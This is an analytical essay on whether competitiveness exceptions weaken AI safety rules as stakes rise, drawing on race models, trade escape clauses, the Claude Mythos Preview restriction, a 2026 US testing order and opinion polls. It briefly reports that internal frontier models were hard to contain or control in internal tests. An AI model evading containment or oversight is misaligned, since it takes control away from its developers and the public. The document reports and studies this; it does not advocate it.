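Under many competitiveness qualifiers, a judge, an official or the developer itself compares the harm a safeguard would prevent with what it costs the industry. More capable AI models raise both. A model that can break into banks' systems could do far more damage than an ordinary chatbot, and the company that sells it first could also earn far more. Enforcement could therefore become stricter or weaker as models improve.

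### A simple illustration

The formula below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a safety requirement survives only if

*pL* > *c* + *wV*

*L* is the loss if a disaster happens, *p* is the probability that the requirement prevents it, and *c* is the fixed cost of complying. *V* is the competitive value that developers give up by complying, such as sales lost to foreign rivals, and *w* is the weight the qualifier gives to that value. *w* is 0 if the law ignores competitiveness and 1 if it counts *V* in full.

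In the table, the possible loss, *L*, starts at $1,000 million, and the value at risk from competition, *V*, starts at $20 million. The fixed cost is $10 million and the weight is 0.5. The stakes, *s*, multiply both *L* and *V*.

| Stakes (*s*) | Cost, *c* + *wV* | Benefit if *p* is 2% | Result | Benefit if *p* is 1% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $15 million | $10 million | Fails | $5 million | Fails |
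| 1 | $20 million | $20 million | Tie | $10 million | Fails |
| 2 | $30 million | $40 million | Survives | $20 million | Fails |
| 10 | $110 million | $200 million | Survives | $100 million | Fails |

If *p* is 2%, each additional unit of stakes adds $20 million of benefit and $10 million of cost, so the requirement becomes easier to defend as AI becomes more powerful. If *p* is 1%, benefit and cost rise at the same rate, so the benefit always falls short of the total cost by the fixed $10 million.

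When the stakes are high, the fixed cost hardly matters. The requirement then survives only if *p* exceeds *wV*/*L*, which is 1% here. If lawmakers raised the weight *w* from 0.5 to 1, that threshold would rise to 2%, and the requirement would fail at every level of stakes even if *p* were 2%.

Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe to within one percentage point, so the outcome depends heavily on who has to prove what. Suppose an agency's experts believe *p* is 2% but can prove only 1% to a court. Under a burden test the agency loses, however large the possible disaster. If developers instead had to prove that *p* was below 1%, the same evidence would probably leave the requirement in place.

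Some qualifiers change only one term in the formula. A developer that uses a rival-contingent clause argues that *p* is small, because attackers can use the rival's model instead. Applying the same duty to every competitor reduces *V*, because customers can't switch to a less regulated product. A feasibility limit doesn't fit the formula, because the agency doesn't have to compare benefits with costs. Such a limit can also become stricter as AI becomes more valuable, since richer companies can afford more safety.

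The illustration assumes that *L* and *V* grow at the same rate, but *V*, the competitive value, might grow faster if the first company to automate AI research gained a lasting lead. Suppose *V* grows with the square of the stakes while *L* still grows in proportion to them, and *p* is 3%. The requirement then applies only when *s* is between about 0.4 and 2.6. Above that range, *V* is so large that the qualifier blocks a requirement that it allowed at lower stakes.

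### Models of technology races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which is 0 if teams don't mind a rival's success and 1 if they consider it as bad as a disaster.

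If no team knows its own skill or any other team's, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Here *μ* is the highest possible skill, *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams. With two teams, full enmity and a *μ* of 1, the safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls by half, both teams choose complete safety. With five teams and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 80%.

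Making the prize and the disaster ten times larger would not change any of these results, because the teams' choices depend on how bad losing is compared with a disaster. Similarly, the ratio of *V* to *L* decides the outcome in the illustration once the stakes are high. On this theory, higher stakes weaken safety only if losing to a rival becomes worse relative to a catastrophe.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can increase the danger. If both teams know each other's skill, the chance of disaster in the two-team example rises from 50% to about 67%, because a close rival gives the leader a reason to cut safety. This complicates rival-contingent clauses, since a developer has to investigate its competitors before using one. But the model's safest case is one where teams don't even know their own skill, which hardly describes companies that constantly test their models.

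*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that choose both when and how carefully to deploy a dangerous technology. A more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but raises the chance of a disaster that harms both. A state that waits may learn to deploy the technology safely, but its rival may win first. In this model, a disaster is always worse than losing, and more enmity never makes the race safer.

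In one example of a race between two states, both always deploy their most powerful version of the technology if doing so has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above that level, the state that is behind can hold back, and above about 20% the leader can too. The overall chance of disaster can therefore fall when the technology becomes more dangerous.

A modest safety improvement can reduce safety overall if it persuades a state to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back. A qualifier that weakens a strong safeguard to a partial one could do the same if the partial safeguard makes a developer confident enough to release the model. This is less likely when enmity between states is high, because they then deploy dangerous versions anyway and even a small improvement helps.

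When enmity between states is high, the greatest danger may come from a state that is behind but can still win. It takes risks that it would avoid if it caught up, whereas a state very far behind gives up. The theory therefore doesn't support a general rule that protecting a country's lead makes everyone safer.

### When a pause serves a country's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies game theory to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all economically relevant work. Two states each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1, and the harm from losing control can be much larger than that.

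Whether racing is better than pausing depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. In a simplified case, suppose a state would certainly win by racing, and would get nothing if it paused and a careful rival won. If racing brings an 85% chance of the benefits of victory and a 15% chance of the catastrophe, pausing is better once the catastrophe is more than about 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. In the full model, the threshold also depends on how far apart the states are, how much more the winner gains than the loser, and how sure the states are that superintelligence is possible.

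Roussel and colleagues describe four possible situations. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause, and if neither does, both race. Between these extremes, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, or the leader may pause while the state behind it races. A promise to match careful competitors could help where trust is the problem, but it would not stop a rival that intends to race regardless.

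In this model, the harm from a catastrophe can grow while the value of victory stays fixed, so a pause eventually becomes the better choice as the stakes rise. In the illustration with *L* and *V*, both rise together, so a pause might never become worthwhile. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised a call for a ban on superintelligence. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes such a ban, argues that a pause by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

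When the rewards for winning are high, an agreement may also prevent a race only if the gap in capability between the states falls within a narrow range. This is true of the arrangement in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

People do not necessarily respond to danger as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe progress and faster, unsafe progress. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, to at most 60% in some games and 90% in others. The higher maximum did not significantly reduce unsafe choices. Players were more likely to choose unsafe progress after their opponent had just done so. That finding comes from exploratory analysis, and the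 players risked only their own payoff, so this is modest evidence about companies that could harm the public. But the results suggest a warning about risk may affect a developer less than news of a rival's release.

### Why an escape clause can make an agreement last

The best theoretical defence of qualifiers comes from research on trade. Most trade agreements have an escape clause, which lets a country temporarily suspend its obligations without leaving the agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) asks why governments would want a clause that lets their partners break a promise.

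In their model, two governments agree to keep trade barriers low, but neither knows how hard its own industries will press for protection. A sudden rise in imports might make it politically impossible for one of them to keep the promise. Without an escape clause, that government breaks the agreement and its partner retaliates, perhaps permanently. With an escape clause, it can raise barriers for a period, pay a penalty and then return to the agreement. A country that can leave temporarily also risks less by joining, so an agreement is easier to reach.

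The penalty for using an escape clause has to be high enough to discourage routine use but low enough that a government under heavy pressure will accept it and stay in the agreement. A country that used the main escape clause of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty that governed much of world trade after 1947, had to compensate the exporters it harmed or accept equivalent retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner report that American industries began 92 cases under the matching US law between 1975 and 1990, and 13 won protection. Governments around the world had used antidumping rules, which don't require compensation, more than 2,000 times since 1970. These figures cover different places and periods, so they only roughly support the claim that countries use exceptions with smaller penalties more often.

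As the stakes rise, a fixed penalty could become too small to deter developers from using an exception. Suppose using the exception costs a developer $5 million, and weaker safeguards would earn it $2 million on one model, $4 million on a second and $8 million on a third. It would use the exception only for the third model. If those gains doubled, it would use the exception for the second model too. The penalty would have to grow with the value of AI to keep the exception rare.

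Most clauses in company frameworks that depend on what rivals do carry no penalty beyond the goodwill a developer might lose by announcing that it has used one. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, an institution must also check that a country has accepted the penalty, whereas companies mostly check themselves.

Mistakes in trade policy are also easier to reverse than mistakes in AI safety. A government can remove a tariff after a year and undo much of the harm, but a developer cannot recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Rosendorff and Milner note that some arms control agreements have no escape mechanism. A temporary exemption from paperwork is therefore much easier to defend than one from a safeguard against irreversible harm.

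### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their own systems. No law required the company to limit the release, and it gave up sales to everyone else.

This seems to match the part of the illustration where the possible loss outweighs competitive value. But Anthropic could still earn money from the selected organisations and use the model itself, so it lost less than it would have by shelving the model. It also had reason to avoid blame for a wave of attacks. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The restriction allowed time for repairs and better safeguards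 but did not keep such capabilities off the market for long.

The evidence about the danger was also mixed. A June review by the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. This would have made it harder for a regulator to defend a ban on release under a strict burden test.

Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) describes the release as a particular cause of the White House's decision to back some safety measures after opposing them. Fortune (2026) also reported growing concern in the banking industry. Banks are potential victims of AI-assisted hacking and have plenty of influence, so politicians heard from businesses on both sides. The victims of a biological attack would have no such lobby before it happened.

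### The federal order on testing

According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology already had voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release, under a process that began in the Biden administration. On 21 May, President Trump planned to sign an order extending the government's early access to new models, but he called off the ceremony a few hours before. He said he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead over China and everyone else.

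Reporters heard other explanations. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites people who said several technology executives could not attend. Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) says the change reportedly followed calls from industry leaders and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser. These explanations could all be true, since the callers may have persuaded Trump that the order would harm competitiveness.

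Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts set 90 days of early access and the signed version set 30. Mitchell called the order scaled-back, while Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, emphasised how far it departed from previous policy. Both descriptions are fair, because the order went further than the administration's earlier position but not as far as the drafts.

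Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber capabilities serious enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to give the model to other trusted partners. The opening section includes the statement of purpose "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". A later clause goes further and rules out using the section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence or permit.

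That clause doesn't stop Congress from requiring a licence, and the order doesn't change agencies' existing legal powers. But a developer that refuses a test doesn't violate the order, and officials cannot use its testing provisions to block the release of a model that does badly. The government gets more information about dangerous models under the order, but companies still decide whether to release them.

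The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the testing framework. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or a starting date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There are good security reasons to keep some cyber tests secret, but outsiders cannot tell what developers agreed to or whether commercial concerns led officials to make the tests easier.

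Trump's statements after June did not move steadily towards regulation. The Associated Press reported in September that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The administration took the possible loss more seriously after Mythos, but it still appeared to give competition much weight.

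### Models held back in November

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the report, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

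This is evidence against the view that companies will release anything profitable. But a developer that keeps a model internal still keeps some of the model's competitive value, because the model can write code and help build its successor. Some staff were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which might widen a company's lead over its rivals. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A developer that stopped training or using such a model while its rivals continued would give up much more.

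### Whether rivalry with China changes public opinion

Officials often cite China when they argue against strict rules. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The argument can also run in the other direction. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang's view that China's lenient approach may give its AI companies a short-term advantage over Western ones. If each government relaxes its rules because the other is lenient, the two have in effect adopted an unwritten rival-contingent clause.

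Voters seem less convinced than officials that competition should come first. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that a majority of American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result from a March poll, though a campaign by creative organisations that wants AI companies to respect copyright paid for the poll.

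Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of Americans called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people more familiar with AI rated leadership as more important. A person can want both leadership and strict rules, so these answers don't contradict the polls on safety.

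None of these polls shows whether hearing about China changes anyone's mind. That would require an experiment in which a random half of respondents read that China was close behind, and everyone then answered the same question about mandatory testing. The published experiments are similar but don't test exactly this.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical AI policies. Respondents in every country preferred policies that put safety ahead of innovation. On average, they also preferred international regulation to national regulation, the opposite of what one would expect if they mainly wanted their own country to win.

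*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an older experiment in which Americans saw different messages about an AI arms race. Most had little effect, but one led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The questions were about military investment and cooperation with China, not safety rules for companies.

Framing can affect support for regulation in other contexts. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative information about AI's environmental effects. The positive information reduced support for regulation. A vivid message about losing to China might do the same, but nobody seems to have tested this properly.

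### Rules that might not have passed

The events of 2026 are too few, and their causes too hard to separate, to show how much a qualifier weakens safety as stakes rise. Mythos made AI look both more dangerous and more valuable, and the same president was responsible for both the May postponement and the June order. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Anthropic made more of its own promises conditional as its models improved, and the EU delayed its high-risk rules, partly because technical standards were missing. British supervisors became much stricter after the 2008 banking crisis, although they still had a duty to consider competitiveness. The losses had already happened by then, so nobody had to be persuaded that they were possible.

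It is also hard to know what would have happened without the qualifier. Cutting the period from 90 days to 30 reduced the government's access by two months if Trump would have signed the 90-day version. But if he would otherwise have signed nothing, the 30-day version gave the government up to a month of access it would not have had.

Suppose a strict rule would prevent 10 disasters over a long period but has a 30% chance of passing, while a qualified version would prevent 6 and has an 80% chance. Proposing the strict rule would prevent 3 disasters on average and proposing the qualified one would prevent 4.8, so a legislator who can propose only one should choose the qualified version. The strict rule is the better choice if its chance of passing is above 48%.

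The governors of California and New York rejected bans on releasing dangerous models and later accepted disclosure laws, which suggests that a strict rule was unlikely to become law in 2024 and 2025. Both made those decisions before Mythos, so legislators may now have less need to make the same compromise.
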